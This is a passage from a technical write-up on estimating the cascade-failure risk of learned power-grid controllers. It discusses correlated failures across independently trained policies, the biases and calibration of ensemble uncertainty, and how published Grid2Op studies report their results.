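$$0.1 \times 0.0055^2 + 0.6 \times 0.0085^2 + 0.3 \times 0.0005^2 \approx 0.0000465.$$

This average equals the squared mean plus the variance between programs, which for policies is the between-policy variance $V$. The two formulas have the same form. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) describes this symmetry as an exact duality between the choice of program and the choice of input.

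In the table, sharing a demand matters far more than sharing a program, largely because 99% of the demands are so easy that no program fails on them. A cascade probability starts from an initiating event, so it leaves out these easy demands. Without $x_1$, sharing the program matters more than sharing the demand. The probability that both fail is then 0.34 for separate programs on separate demands, 0.37 for separate programs on the same demand, and 0.46 for copies on separate demands.

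### Identical components in a nuclear plant

The state-of-knowledge correlation, described earlier for two identical pumps, also applies to copies of a controller that face separate demands. Drouin and colleagues give an example with two valves in parallel, where the system fails only if both valves stay shut. The valves share the same uncertain failure probability, which has a mean of 0.0015. The mean of its square is 0.000006, so the system fails with probability 0.000006. Drawing the two valves' failure probabilities separately would give 0.0015², or 0.00000225, which is too low by a factor of about 2.7. It would also understate the variance of the system's failure probability by a factor of about 50.

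The correction is usually small for a whole plant, partly because many accident sequences do not involve several components of the same kind. EPRI's *Treatment of Parameter and Model Uncertainty for Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2008), a guide from the power industry's research institute, reports that the correction added less than 10% to core damage frequency in several plant models. For pairs of components of the same kind whose failure rate is uncertain by a factor of 3, the correction stays below 10% if such pairs contribute less than about 18% of the total risk. If the rate is uncertain by a factor of 10, their share has to be below about 2%.

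Policy ensembles may need a much larger correction. For two copies on separate demands, the joint failure probability is higher than the independent figure by the factor

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[p^2]}{\bar p^{\,2}} = 1 + \frac{V}{\bar p^{\,2}}.$$

In the earlier example, where one policy in ten causes a cascade on 10% of events and the others never do, this factor is 10 for two copies and 100 for three. The grid model might also have the same controller at every site, in which case most of the serious cascades would involve copies.

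The state-of-knowledge correlation covers only uncertainty about a shared failure rate. Copies of a policy can also fail together because they face the same demand, which is closer to what nuclear analysts call a common-cause failure. EPRI treats the two effects separately and notes that common-cause failures tend to contribute more.

### Two sites in one cascade

Controllers at two substations in the same cascade receive different measurements, so neither column of the two-by-two table describes them exactly. Even copies can respond differently if their inputs differ slightly. Littlewood and colleagues cite a study of Tandem computers, which ran two loosely synchronised copies of the same software. The second copy kept the system running through 82% of the failures caused by software faults. In another experiment, researchers slightly changed inputs on which a program had failed. The chance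 that it failed again ranged from 0 to 99%, depending on the fault.

The analyst should take each site's measurements from the grid model and run the policy on them, because assuming that copies always fail together would be too pessimistic for some faults, and treating their demands as separate would be too optimistic for others.

For controllers that do face the same demand, an ensemble makes the Eckhardt and Lee model more useful than it was for hand-written software. Littlewood and colleagues consider $\theta(x)$ almost impossible to estimate in practice, since it would take many independently written versions of the program. Retraining supplies those versions. The analyst can run all $K$ policies through the same list of simulated events and count how many fail on each. If $m$ policies fail on an event, the share of pairs in which both fail is

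$$\frac{m(m-1)}{K(K-1)}.$$

For each event, we can calculate the share of pairs of different policies in which both fail. Averaging this share over the events estimates the probability that two separately trained policies fail together. If 5 of 50 policies fail on an event, the share is (5 × 4)/(50 × 49), or about 0.0082. Squaring the observed failure rate would give 0.01, which is slightly too high because it includes pairing each policy with itself.

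### Programs that fail on the same tests

Knight and Leveson tested in 1986 whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. On a million test cases, the versions failed together much more often than independent programs would have. Littlewood and colleagues report that groups of three versions that took a majority vote were still, on average, about ten times as reliable as single versions, although some groups were less reliable than some single versions.

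Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems that write code in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They used 23 language models in five coding tools and asked for the program in three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed an acceptance test of 200 cases. On a million further cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

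Programs written with different coding tools often failed in the same way. In 158 pairs from different tools, both programs failed at least once, and 87 of these pairs failed on exactly the same cases. The main cause was a geometry mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them. All of these programs had passed the acceptance test.

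Majority voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of the reduction came from outvoting one very bad program, which accounted for more than half of all the single-program failures. Without it, the average for single programs would have been about 173. Ron and colleagues also found that 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups of three had no failures. But 27 of the 48 programs had no failures on their own, and any group with at least two of them must also have none, which accounts for 10,296 groups. Of the other 7,000 groups, which had at least two flawed programs, 22% had no failures.

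These experiments tested written programs rather than trained controllers, and none involved infrastructure. They still suggest that having different developers is not enough reason to multiply two controllers' failure probabilities as if the failures were independent.

### Forced diversity

Instead of hoping that separate teams will make different mistakes, a developer can require them to use different methods. Littlewood and Miller extended the model to this case by giving each method its own difficulty function. If one program comes from method A and the other from method B, the probability that both fail on the same demand is

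$$\mathbb{E}[\theta_A \theta_B] = \mathbb{E}[\theta_A]\,\mathbb{E}[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B).$$

Policies from two different training recipes can in theory fail together less often than if their failures were independent, because the covariance between their failure rates can be negative. Suppose half of all emergencies are storms and half are sensor faults. Recipe A produces policies that fail on 9% of storms and 1% of sensor faults, and recipe B produces the reverse. Both fail on 5% of emergencies overall, so if failures were independent, two policies would fail together with probability 0.0025. Two separately trained policies from recipe A fail together with probability 0.0041, while one from each recipe fail together with probability 0.0009.

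Diversity does not make up for a poor second method. If recipe B's policies failed on 10% of each kind of emergency, a mixed pair would fail together with probability 0.005, which is higher than for two policies from recipe A. Littlewood and colleagues also see no way to justify assuming in advance that a real system will have a negative covariance.

These results apply to systems that fail only if every program fails. A system that needs a majority of its programs to work can be more likely to fail with separate programs than with copies. In the five-demand example, a single program fails on demand $x_4$ with probability 0.7, but a majority of three separate programs fails on it with probability 0.784. Over all five demands, the majority vote fails with probability 0.0063 with separate programs and 0.0058 with three copies.

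AI-written code provides a large test of forced diversity. Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, generated programs with 14 language models for three small mathematical tasks and compared them with thousands of older human submissions to a programming site. They calculated how many times less often a pair fails together than a single program fails. For two of the tasks, the improvement factors were:

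| Task, and failure probability of a single program | Two human programs | Two AI programs | One of each | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3n+1, 0.0001 | 168 | 3,345 | 6,342 | 10,000 |
| Factovisors, 0.00001 | 212 | 119 | 407 | 100,000 |

The mixed pairs did best on both tasks, but on Factovisors they still failed together about 250 times as often as independent programs would. On 3n+1, programs from some other mixed pools failed together less often than independent programs would, a negative correlation that Littlewood and Miller had shown to be possible. Using different programming languages also helped in many cases.

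The largest factors should be read with caution because they depend on a few flawed programs and on whether those programs happen to share a fault. To study reliable programs, Almeida and colleagues discarded the worst ones step by step, until most of those left in each pool were perfect.

### Whether better models fail alike

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether more capable AI models have more correlated failures. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 224 programming problems. Majority votes among three programs gave 43% of the improvement expected if failures were independent, and 27% when all three programs came from the same model. Stronger models had less correlated failures than weaker ones, apparently because they avoided simple errors that the weaker models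 shared. But no combination was more reliable than the strongest model alone.

In the results Nogueira and colleagues report, failures were modestly more correlated on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size, than on ordinary tests. The correlation was roughly 0.8 on edge cases and 0.7 on ordinary tests, so failures were far from independent on both. These figures come from dividing the reported scores, 3.39 and 2.04, by $\sqrt{T-1}$, where $T$ is the number of tests, because each score is the ordinary correlation coefficient multiplied by that factor. The scores differ more than the correlations because there were about twice as many edge cases as ordinary tests.

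Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, found the opposite pattern in financial trading. They gave seven language models 64 market scenarios and recorded how much each model would buy or sell. They removed the part of each model's trades that followed from the gap between the price and the asset's true value, then measured how strongly the remainders correlated between models. The remainders correlated more strongly in more capable pairs, whether or not the models came from the same company. Two strong models from different companies behaved more alike than two weak models from the same company.

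This matters to an operator who buys from several vendors to avoid shared failures, but the evidence is limited. Seven models form 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so the pairs are not independent observations. Ross and colleagues list eight models, two from each of four companies. Any seven of these include only three same-company pairs, too few to rule out an effect of the company.

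The two studies also measured different things. Nogueira and colleagues counted wrong answers. The remainders in the trading study can include sensible responses to price trends or analysts' views, and good models might agree on those responses because the responses are sensible. The results are therefore compatible, because stronger models may share fewer simple mistakes and still respond alike when there is no single right answer. A grid emergency could involve both kinds of decision.

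Ross and colleagues also show why adding more controllers may not average out a shared tendency. If $N$ agents have remainders with variance $\sigma^2$ and average correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average is

$$\frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2}{N} + \rho\,\sigma^2.$$

Only the first term shrinks as $N$ grows. In their data, the variance was 0.021 for a single model and could not fall below 0.010 no matter how many models were used.

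### Controllers that react to one another

The Eckhardt–Lee and Littlewood–Miller models assume that one program's actions do not change the demand on another. This is reasonable for two channels that can each shut down a reactor, but not for controllers in a cascade. When one controller opens a line, power moves to other lines, and the next controller has to respond to the changed flows.

Separate tests can miss such a failure. Suppose two parallel lines connect two areas, with a controller at each end, and a certain fault requires opening exactly one line. Half of the training runs produce policies that open the north line, and the other half produce policies that open the south line. Every policy succeeds when tested alone, so the difficulty of this fault is zero and the model predicts no joint failures. But two separately trained controllers have a 50% chance of opening different lines,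 which cuts the connection. Copies that receive the same measurements always open the same line and succeed.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers test AI systems in isolation, although the systems will interact in use. It warns that systems that adapt to one another can create feedback loops, and that errors tolerable in one system can compound in a network. The report classifies these risks but does not estimate how likely they are in a power grid.

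The market simulations of Ross and colleagues include interaction of this kind, since every trade moves the price that all the traders see next. The AI traders in each simulated market were copies of one language model, and any other traders bought and sold at random. Adding AI traders with accurate information kept the price closer to the asset's true value. In another experiment, every AI trader read commentary claiming that the signal of the true value was 25–30% too high. When all the traders were AI, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. No market mixed different models, so the experiment does not show whether separate draws would have reduced the error. The market was also simple, with a single asset.

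For a grid, the analyst has to simulate all the drawn policies together, acting on the same power flows. At each stage, the simulator gives every controller its local measurements, collects the actions, applies them with realistic delays and recalculates the flows. The delays matter because a controller that acts a second later may measure a grid that its neighbour has already changed.

If the controllers come from separate training runs, the analyst should use a different member of the ensemble at each site, because using the same member twice would simulate copies. With two sites and 20 equally weighted members, independent draws would pick the same member for both sites 5% of the time.

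Twenty policies can be assigned to two different sites in 380 ways without using the same policy twice, so a small ensemble provides many combinations to simulate. These combinations are not independent observations, because each policy appears in 38 of them. If one unusual policy interacts badly with every other policy, it causes failures in all 38, but the analyst has seen only one training run that produced such a policy.

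## When the ensemble's spread misstates the uncertainty

If an analyst trains 20 policies and all of them have a cascade probability near 0.01, their agreement is weak evidence of safety. The policies share a reward, a training simulator and a network design, and a flaw in any of these can lead all of them to the same mistake.

For example, an overloaded line might trip after 20 seconds on the real grid but after a minute in the training simulator. Every policy then learns to wait 40 seconds in case the overload clears by itself. If the risk simulation uses the correct 20 seconds, all 20 policies act too late, and their cascade probabilities might all be near 0.3. If the risk simulation also uses a minute, the probabilities are all near 0.01. The spread is equally small in both cases, but the first estimate is right and the second is too low by a factor of 30.

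### Shared bias

Let $q$ be the cascade probability of the installed controller on the real grid, and $m^*$ the average of $q$ over all the controllers that the developer's training could have produced. Let $m$ be the average that the analyst would get from an unlimited number of policies in the risk simulation. The estimate from $K$ policies, $\hat{\bar p}$, then differs from the truth by

$$\hat{\bar p} - q = \underbrace{(\hat{\bar p} - m)}_{\text{sampling error}} + \underbrace{(m - m^*)}_{\text{shared bias } b} + \underbrace{(m^* - q)}_{\text{spread}}.$$

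The spread term remains because the operator installs one policy, which may differ from the average. If the analyst's training runs are independent of the developer's, and both have between-policy variance $V$, the expected squared error is

$$\frac{V}{K} + b^2 + V,$$

leaving out simulation noise. Training more policies reduces only $V/K$. With a standard deviation of 0.02 across policies and a shared bias of −0.05, the errors are:

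| Policies | Standard error of the mean | Typical error in the estimate of $q$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0089 | 0.0546 |
| 20 | 0.0045 | 0.0540 |
| 1,000 | 0.0006 | 0.0539 |

Comparing the policies with each other cannot reveal $b$, because it cancels in the difference between any two of them.

Combining the members does not remove a shared bias either. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a robot policy that received the same instruction in several wordings and carried out the most typical of the resulting actions. Its success rate fell from 85.6% to 68.8%. The consensus cancelled errors specific to one wording but kept the bias the wordings shared.

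In *Position*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue that the common methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty are incomplete, partly because disagreement between models can reflect the variance due to training data and training randomness but leaves out bias. Bias arises when the networks cannot represent the true function or when training steers them away from it.

The paper's running example is the curve $y = \sin\big(1/(5(x+0.16)^3)\big)$, which oscillates rapidly at small $x$ and is smooth at large $x$. A deep ensemble was trained on data from this curve, with added noise that was close to zero at small $x$. Regularisation, which discourages networks from fitting complicated curves, made the members miss the oscillations in the same way. The ensemble's epistemic uncertainty was therefore low where its predictions were wrong. Each network also estimates the noise in the data,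 and this estimate was too high in that region because it included the prediction error.

Jiménez and colleagues also compared a 10-member ensemble with a reference made from 20 freshly drawn datasets and 10 seeds. The ensemble's spread was too small because its members had all trained on the same data, which left out the variation between datasets. Generating new training cases for every run would include that variation but would not remove the bias.

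The network's design alone can make the members agree. Many networks use ReLU units, which make the output piecewise linear, so the prediction continues in a straight line outside the training data. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) tested an ensemble of such networks on a function that falls off as $1/r^2$, at distances outside the training range. The members' disagreement was only 0.09 times their error, because they all extended the curve in the same direction.

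An ensemble's disagreement can fall even as its prediction error grows. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, trained three networks to predict what happens when a simulated robot pushes a block, and then made the floor slippery. Prediction error grew by a factor of 2.79, while disagreement fell to 0.77 times its earlier level. An alarm based on disagreement, set to go off in 5% of normal runs, went off in 2% of the slippery ones. A change in lighting, which has no effect on the physics, raised disagreement more than any change in friction did.

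Khan and Šiljak traced the failure to the information the networks used, which included the block's position but not its response to earlier pushes. A change in friction shows up only in that response. They trained their three networks for far less time than the original developers trained theirs, but they found the same blind spot in the original. These networks predict motion rather than choose actions, but a grid policy could fail in a similar way if its inputs omitted the quantity that changes in an emergency.

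### Graph networks that converge on one function

A graph neural network is a natural design for a controller of a power grid, because its calculations follow the connections of the grid itself. Each node repeatedly combines its own data with messages from its neighbours. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, tested ensembles of such networks on eight datasets. One of them, PEMS, is a road network on which the task is to fill in missing traffic speeds:

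| Method | Negative log-likelihood | Typical error in speed |
|---|---|---|
| The same prediction everywhere | 1.37 | 16.4 |
| One graph network | 2.51 | 13.5 |
| Ensemble of five graph networks | 2.39 | 13.6 |
| Bayesian graph network | 1.32 | 13.4 |
| Gaussian process on the graph | 0.98 | 11.1 |

The negative log-likelihood penalises confident errors, so lower is better. The ensemble predicted speeds more accurately than a constant prediction did, but it was so overconfident that its score was worse. The Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the measured roads, did best.

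PEMS was the worst case. On six other datasets, including citations and molecules, the ensembles beat a constant prediction but gained little over a single network. They assigned less than 1% more probability to the correct answers when choosing a category, and typically about 5% more when predicting a number. The gain on well-known image benchmarks is about 20%. Ensembles of ten did no better than ensembles of five.

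Vieira and colleagues call the cause *epistemic collapse*, in which separately trained graph networks end up computing nearly the same function. Averaging the members' weights usually produced a network that did worse than a single member, which shows that the weights still differed. The members also agreed when they should have been less certain. On one dataset, the share of variation that the ensemble explained fell from 60% to 36% for nodes whose neighbours were unusually well connected, but its advantage over a single network stayed below 3%.

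They explain the collapse with a bound on disagreement. For predictions $z$ on the nodes of a graph, define the energy as the sum of $(z_i - z_j)^2$ over all connected pairs. Passing messages between neighbours tends to keep this energy low. If every network fits the training nodes exactly and the average energy is at most $\rho$, the variances of the predictions, added up over all nodes, satisfy

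$$V_{\text{epi}} \le \frac{\rho - \mathcal{E}_{\min}}{\lambda_U}.$$

Here $\mathcal{E}_{\min}$ is the lowest energy that fits the training data, and $\lambda_U$ is larger when the remaining nodes are better connected to the training nodes. For example, suppose three substations are in a row, with known values of 0 and 1 at the two ends. The lowest-energy prediction for the middle is 0.5, so $\mathcal{E}_{\min} = 0.5$, and $\lambda_U = 2$. If the networks' average energy is at most 0.52, the variance in the middle is at most 0.01, so the standard deviation there is at most 0.1, whether the true value is 0.5 or 5.

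A small spread among graph-network controllers may result from their shared design. If the installed controller is also a graph network trained the same way, the small spread correctly indicates that it probably acts like those in the ensemble. It does not indicate that their shared action is right, or that a controller of another design would take it.

It is unclear how far the collapse extends to controllers. Vieira and colleagues studied networks that learn from known answers, and their bound depends on the networks fitting those answers. A reinforcement-learning agent has no such answers, and its actions affect what it experiences, so different runs can learn from different cascades. A controller also has to pick one action, and two networks whose scores nearly match on every line can still open different lines. An analyst should measure the spread in actions and cascade probabilities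 directly, after training is complete. *Uncertainty Estimation using Variance-Gated Distributions* (2025) found that ensemble diversity collapsed during training, so half-trained policies may disagree more than finished ones.

### Evidence in favour of ensembles

Ensembles do better than the alternatives in most benchmarks. Gillis and Trappenberg report that deep ensembles consistently beat approximate Bayesian methods on accuracy, calibration (whether the stated confidence matches how often predictions are right) and recognising unfamiliar inputs. They also cite work suggesting that the advantage shrinks once the individual networks are calibrated, and that some common scores exaggerate it.

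In Jain and Bates's retraining experiment, training randomness caused most of the epistemic uncertainty. An ordinary ensemble's uncertainty was about 90% as large as the part caused by training randomness, and the correlation between the two was about 0.95.

This conflicts with Jiménez and colleagues less than it seems to. Jain and Bates compared the ensemble with other networks of the same kind, so their comparison would not reveal a bias common to all of them. Benchmarks do compare predictions with the truth, but a method can rank first on a benchmark and still be overconfident. The ranking can also change with the type of network, as on the road data, where the Bayesian graph network had a far better likelihood than the ensemble. These results support retraining as a way to measure variation between runs, but they provide little evidence about errors that the runs share.

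### Ensembles that are too wide

An ensemble can also overstate the uncertainty by including policies that no operator would deploy. Suppose that 16 of 20 policies have a cascade probability of 0.01, and the other four, whose training failed, have 0.5. The mean is 0.108 and the standard deviation is 0.196. If the acceptance test would have rejected the four failures, the mean should be 0.01 and the standard deviation zero. An operator who relied on all 20 policies might instead choose a conventional controller with a cascade probability of 0.05, five times that of the learned one.

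Shrinking the training data has a similar effect. *BCPPO* (2026) describes an experiment with critics, networks that estimate how well a policy will do. Removing a particular part of the training data made the critics' disagreement a better signal of unfamiliar states. By one measure of familiarity, the signal's score rose from 0.585 to 0.753, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. By the same measure, the disagreement became no better at predicting the critics' errors. If the developer trained on all the data but an analyst withholds a quarter of it from each run, the ensemble represents controllers that are less well trained than the real one.

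Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating an estimate of epistemic uncertainty as a lower bound, which is a sensible warning about bias. But the estimate can be too high if the ensemble includes variants that could not be deployed. Jiménez and colleagues also found that some Bayesian methods gave wide estimates on small datasets because the networks had not learned the function. An ensemble's spread can be too wide in ordinary operation and too narrow in emergencies if some members are badly trained and all of them share a flawed model of how lines trip.

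### Consistent training runs

Training methods such as QED make runs act more alike, which lowers $V$. This is useful because a test of one policy reveals more about the others. The shared bias remains, however, so the expected squared error approaches $b^2$ as $V$ approaches zero.

Hussing and colleagues point out that an algorithm could be perfectly consistent by always producing the same constant policy. In a grid, that policy could be to do nothing or to always open line 12. QED makes runs similar by pulling every policy towards a common reference, which chooses all actions with equal probability. That reference is not necessarily safe in a grid, since random switching made cascades larger than no control did in the tests by Sami and colleagues on 46 lines. In rarely visited states, where a run's estimates may never converge, the pull could stay strong and the policies could agree on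 nearly random behaviour.

### Varied recipes and randomised priors

Changing the training recipe can expose a recipe-dependent bias that changing only the seed would miss. In *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025), a particle-physics study, an ensemble of small networks had the same bias in its individual members and in their mean, while larger networks trained ten times as long had almost no bias.

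The recipes have to differ in ways that make the networks' errors less correlated. *Hidden Clones* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, found that errors were correlated mainly within families of similar architectures. Three versions of one graph network may therefore be less informative than one graph network and one network of a different kind. But no choice of networks will expose an error in a simulator they all train in. Khan and Šiljak likewise expect that a more diverse ensemble would not fix their robot's blind spot if every member still ignored the block's response.

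If the analyst already knows the vendor's recipe, policies from other recipes do not belong in the ensemble, because they would make its spread too wide. They are still useful as a separate check, because if they act differently from the ensemble in some emergency, the analyst can investigate which action is right.

*Randomised priors* increase disagreement in states that the training data do not cover. As *A Planning Framework for Adaptive Labeling* (2025) describes the method, the output of member $m$ is

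$$f_m(x) = g_m(x) + \alpha\, p_m(x),$$

where $p_m$ is a random network that training never changes and $g_m$ is a network that learns as usual. Near the training data, $g_m$ learns to cancel the random part. Elsewhere the random parts remain, and they differ between members. The analyst chooses $\alpha$, and a larger value gives a larger spread, so the width in unfamiliar states is partly an assumption.

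The type of random network used as the prior also matters. In a test with two clusters of training data, *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) found that the uncertainty between the clusters still collapsed when the prior was an ordinary network, but grew with distance from the data when the prior was of another type.

Policies built this way are variants that nobody would deploy, unless the vendor also adds a random network to its controller. They can help an analyst find states in which the training data do not determine what to do, but their spread is not an estimate of $V$. They also cannot reveal an error in the training data, because training makes every member fit those data.

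### Checking the spread on withheld emergencies

Calibration compares the spread with actual errors. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026) trained five networks to predict air pressure and friction on the surfaces of cars. The ensemble's 95% intervals contained only 68% of the true values. The researchers then used 100 cars held out from training to find how much to widen the intervals. Multiplying the spread by between 2.6 and 3.4, depending on the quantity, raised coverage to 95% on another 100 cars.

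The correction also worked for body styles missing from the training data, where coverage was again about 95%. On estate cars, however, the error in pressure grew by 35% while the spread grew by only 11%, and a fixed multiplier cannot correct that mismatch. In a second test, on aircraft wing sections at unfamiliar angles, two other uncertainty methods had errors 2.0 and 4.7 times as large as the stated uncertainty, even after calibration. An analyst should therefore calibrate on emergencies rather than on everyday operation, and keep those emergencies out of the training data.

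For a policy ensemble, the comparison needs a controller from outside the ensemble. Suppose a vendor runs the installed controller on $n$ withheld emergencies and finds a cascade probability of $q_j$ in emergency $j$. If the ensemble's mean and standard deviation for that emergency are $\bar p_j$ and $\sigma_j$, the multiplier is

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_j \frac{(q_j - \bar p_j)^2}{\sigma_j^2}}.$$

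A value of $s$ near 1 means the spread is about right, and a value of 3 means it is three times too narrow. With the earlier bias of −0.05 and standard deviation of 0.02, $s$ would be about 2.7. The analyst should also check the average of $q_j - \bar p_j$. If it is consistently near 0.05, raising the estimate by 0.05 is better than widening the range in both directions.

Fifty emergencies with one controller are much weaker evidence than they appear, because an unusual policy could be two standard deviations from the mean in all fifty even if the ensemble is perfectly calibrated. Results from several past controllers would be more informative. If the vendor runs the test in the analyst's own simulator, any error in the simulator affects $q_j$ and $\bar p_j$ alike, and only records of real disturbances or a more accurate simulator can expose that bias.

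### An allowance for shared error

An analyst who cannot measure the shared bias can still allow for it. One method that Tangsali and colleagues tested on cars adds a separate variance for the errors that remain after training. This variance made up most of the stated uncertainty, and the method's 95% intervals contained 90% of the true values even before calibration. But the same method produced the 4.7-fold errors on wing sections, so an allowance learned from familiar cases may be much too small for an emergency.

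For a cascade probability, the allowance for shared bias will often have to come from judgement and past comparisons of the simulator with real blackouts. If the plausible size of the bias is $B$, the total standard deviation is $\sqrt{V + B^2}$. With standard deviations of 0.02 across policies and 0.05 for the bias, this is 0.054, and training more policies does not reduce it. For small probabilities, it is better to express the bias as a factor, because subtracting can give negative values. An analyst who thinks the simulator could be wrong by a factor of 3 either way would turn an estimate of 0.01 into a range from about 0.003 to 0.03. Within one pass of the simulation's outer loop, the same factor has to apply to every event and every controller, because a shared error does not average out.

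### Ranges in place of a single probability

Sometimes the analyst cannot defend any particular set of weights. In that case, the analyst can calculate the mean cascade probability for every set of weights that seems reasonable and report the lowest and highest results:

$$\underline{p} = \min_{w \in C} \sum_i w_i\, p_i, \qquad \overline{p} = \max_{w \in C} \sum_i w_i\, p_i.$$

The set $C$ of acceptable distributions is called a *credal set*. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025) uses credal sets to represent a lack of knowledge, and illustrates a related idea with a die on which faces 1 and 2 are hidden. If a hidden face comes up a third of the time, the probability of a 1 or a 2 is 1/3, but the probability of a 1 alone could be anything from 0 to 1/3.

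In the earlier example, policies from recipe A had an average cascade probability of 0.02 and those from recipe B 0.20. If the analyst can defend only the claim that A is at least as likely as B, the ensemble mean could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.11. An operator who would tolerate a mean of 0.15 can accept the controller without knowing the exact weights on A and B, but one whose limit is 0.05 would need to pin them down further before deciding.

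If the analyst allows any weights on individual policies, the range runs from the lowest $p_i$ to the highest. Training more policies can widen this range but cannot narrow it, and a single extreme policy determines each end. The range also does not cover bias that the policies share. If the same simulator error gives every policy a cascade probability of 0.01, both ends are 0.01.

### Whether ensemble frequencies are probabilities

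Suppose 3 of 20 policies exceed the tolerable limit. Researchers disagree about whether an analyst may conclude from such a count that the installed controller has a 15% probability of exceeding it.

The 15% would follow directly if the ensemble were an approximate Bayesian posterior, but that interpretation is disputed. Jiménez and colleagues call epistemic uncertainty in machine learning "still a heuristic concept". Manchingal considers sets of probabilities rather than single ones. *BCPPO* warns that its measure of disagreement is neither the probability of an extreme event nor a guarantee that a policy is safe.

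If a developer trains the controller by a known recipe, the 15% is an ordinary estimate of how often that recipe gives a policy above the limit in the risk simulation, and the ensemble does not have to be a posterior. With only 20 runs, the 95% interval is 3% to 38%. Even if the developer always uses seed 42 instead of drawing a seed at random, the frequency is still a reasonable probability for the result, as long as the analyst has no reason to think that seed 42 gives better or worse policies than other seeds.

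The weight given to each recipe is a judgement, because no random process with known odds picked the vendor's software library. The analyst should therefore keep the weights separate from the frequencies. If 15% of policies from recipe A and 40% from recipe B exceed the limit, a weight of 0.7 on A gives a combined estimate of 22.5%. An operator who prefers a weight of 0.5 can recalculate and get 27.5%.

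## Applying the method to power-grid control

Power grids are a good place to try a policy ensemble because researchers already have learned controllers and cascade simulators for them. Published studies contain most of the parts the method needs, but none has all of them.

### The Grid2Op test environment

Most researchers who train agents for transmission grids use Grid2Op, an open-source simulator from RTE, which runs France's transmission grid. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) describes its rules. An episode usually covers about a month in five-minute steps. Demand and generation change at every step, and the agent can open or close a line, rearrange the connections inside a substation, or change a generator's output. A line disconnects if it stays above its limit for more than two steps or exceeds twice its limit. Some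 versions add planned maintenance and an "opponent" that disconnects lines at random. The grids range from 5 to 118 buses, the nodes where lines, generators and loads meet.

The episode ends as soon as any load or generator loses its connection. The usual score is survival, the share of the month that passes before this happens.

Two agents can have nearly the same survival rate but very different cascade probabilities. Suppose one agent lets ten emergencies develop in a month, each with a 2% chance of ending in a blackout, while another lets only two develop, each with a 10% chance. The first completes 82% of months and the second 81%, although a cascade is five times as likely under the second once an emergency develops. Survival also doesn't reflect the size of a blackout, since the episode ends in the same way whether one town loses power or the whole grid does.

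### Training runs and test episodes in published studies

The following studies show how researchers usually test these controllers. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark developed with grid operators and built on Grid2Op, and tests standard algorithms on it. *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (de Mol, Viebahn and colleagues, 2025) divides a 14-bus grid among regional agents. Each agent proposes a change, and a coordinator picks one of the proposals. *RL for Mitigating Cascading Failures* (Dwivedi, Tajer and colleagues, 2024) trains agents to switch lines when an overload threatens.

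In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Multi-Stage Cascading Failure Mitigation*, Meng, Xu and Zhu (2025) wrote their own simulator instead of using Grid2Op. The simulated grid loses lines in up to three rounds, as it might in an earthquake with aftershocks, and the agent sets the output of every generator in each round.

| Study | Training runs | Test episodes | Main result | Results for each run |
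|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marchesini and colleagues | 5 per method | Last 500 episodes of training | Best 118-bus agent survives 28% of a month | No, averages |
| de Mol and colleagues | 10 per design, but only 2 finished for the costliest | About 200 months | Best 14-bus agent survives 1,122 of 8,064 steps under random line outages | Learning curves for two designs; test scores for the best run only |
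| Meng and colleagues | 1 per grid | 1,000 | Wins 95.5% on 14 buses and 97.8% on 118 | Only one run |
| Dwivedi and colleagues | Not stated | 34 months on 118 buses | Survives 5,767 of 8,062 steps | No, best model only |

In the first row, agents trained with the PPO algorithm survived an average of 28% of the month, or about eight days, with help from a hand-written rule that restores the grid's normal layout in calm periods. Without the rule, PPO survived 4%. The 28% is an average over five runs, which could have produced five similar policies, or one that survives the whole month and four that survive a tenth of it. Marchesini and colleagues shade the standard error on their training curves, which gives some idea of the spread but does not show the individual policies.

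de Mol and colleagues did plot individual runs, and the plots changed how they reported their results. In their costliest design, the regional agents simulate every available action and only the coordinator learns. Under random line outages, some seeds of this design stayed at a modest level while others improved steeply. The researchers decided that an average over all seeds would misrepresent this and showed the average of the high-performing seeds only. That is reasonable if the question is what the design can achieve. For a risk estimate it removes the policies that matter most, unless the operator's acceptance test would also reject them.

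They suggest that the agent learns to choose safer actions from only a few of the random outages, and that it learned this in only some runs. But eight of the ten runs never finished, so some of the weaker ones might have improved later.

The 95.5% win rate of Meng and colleagues has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.955 \times 0.045}{1000}} \approx 0.0066,$$

or about 0.7 percentage points. This describes the luck of the test episodes for one trained model and says nothing about the next training run. If win rates varied between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, the error in the recipe's average win rate would be about 3.1 points. Testing the same model on 100,000 episodes would reduce that only to 3.0.

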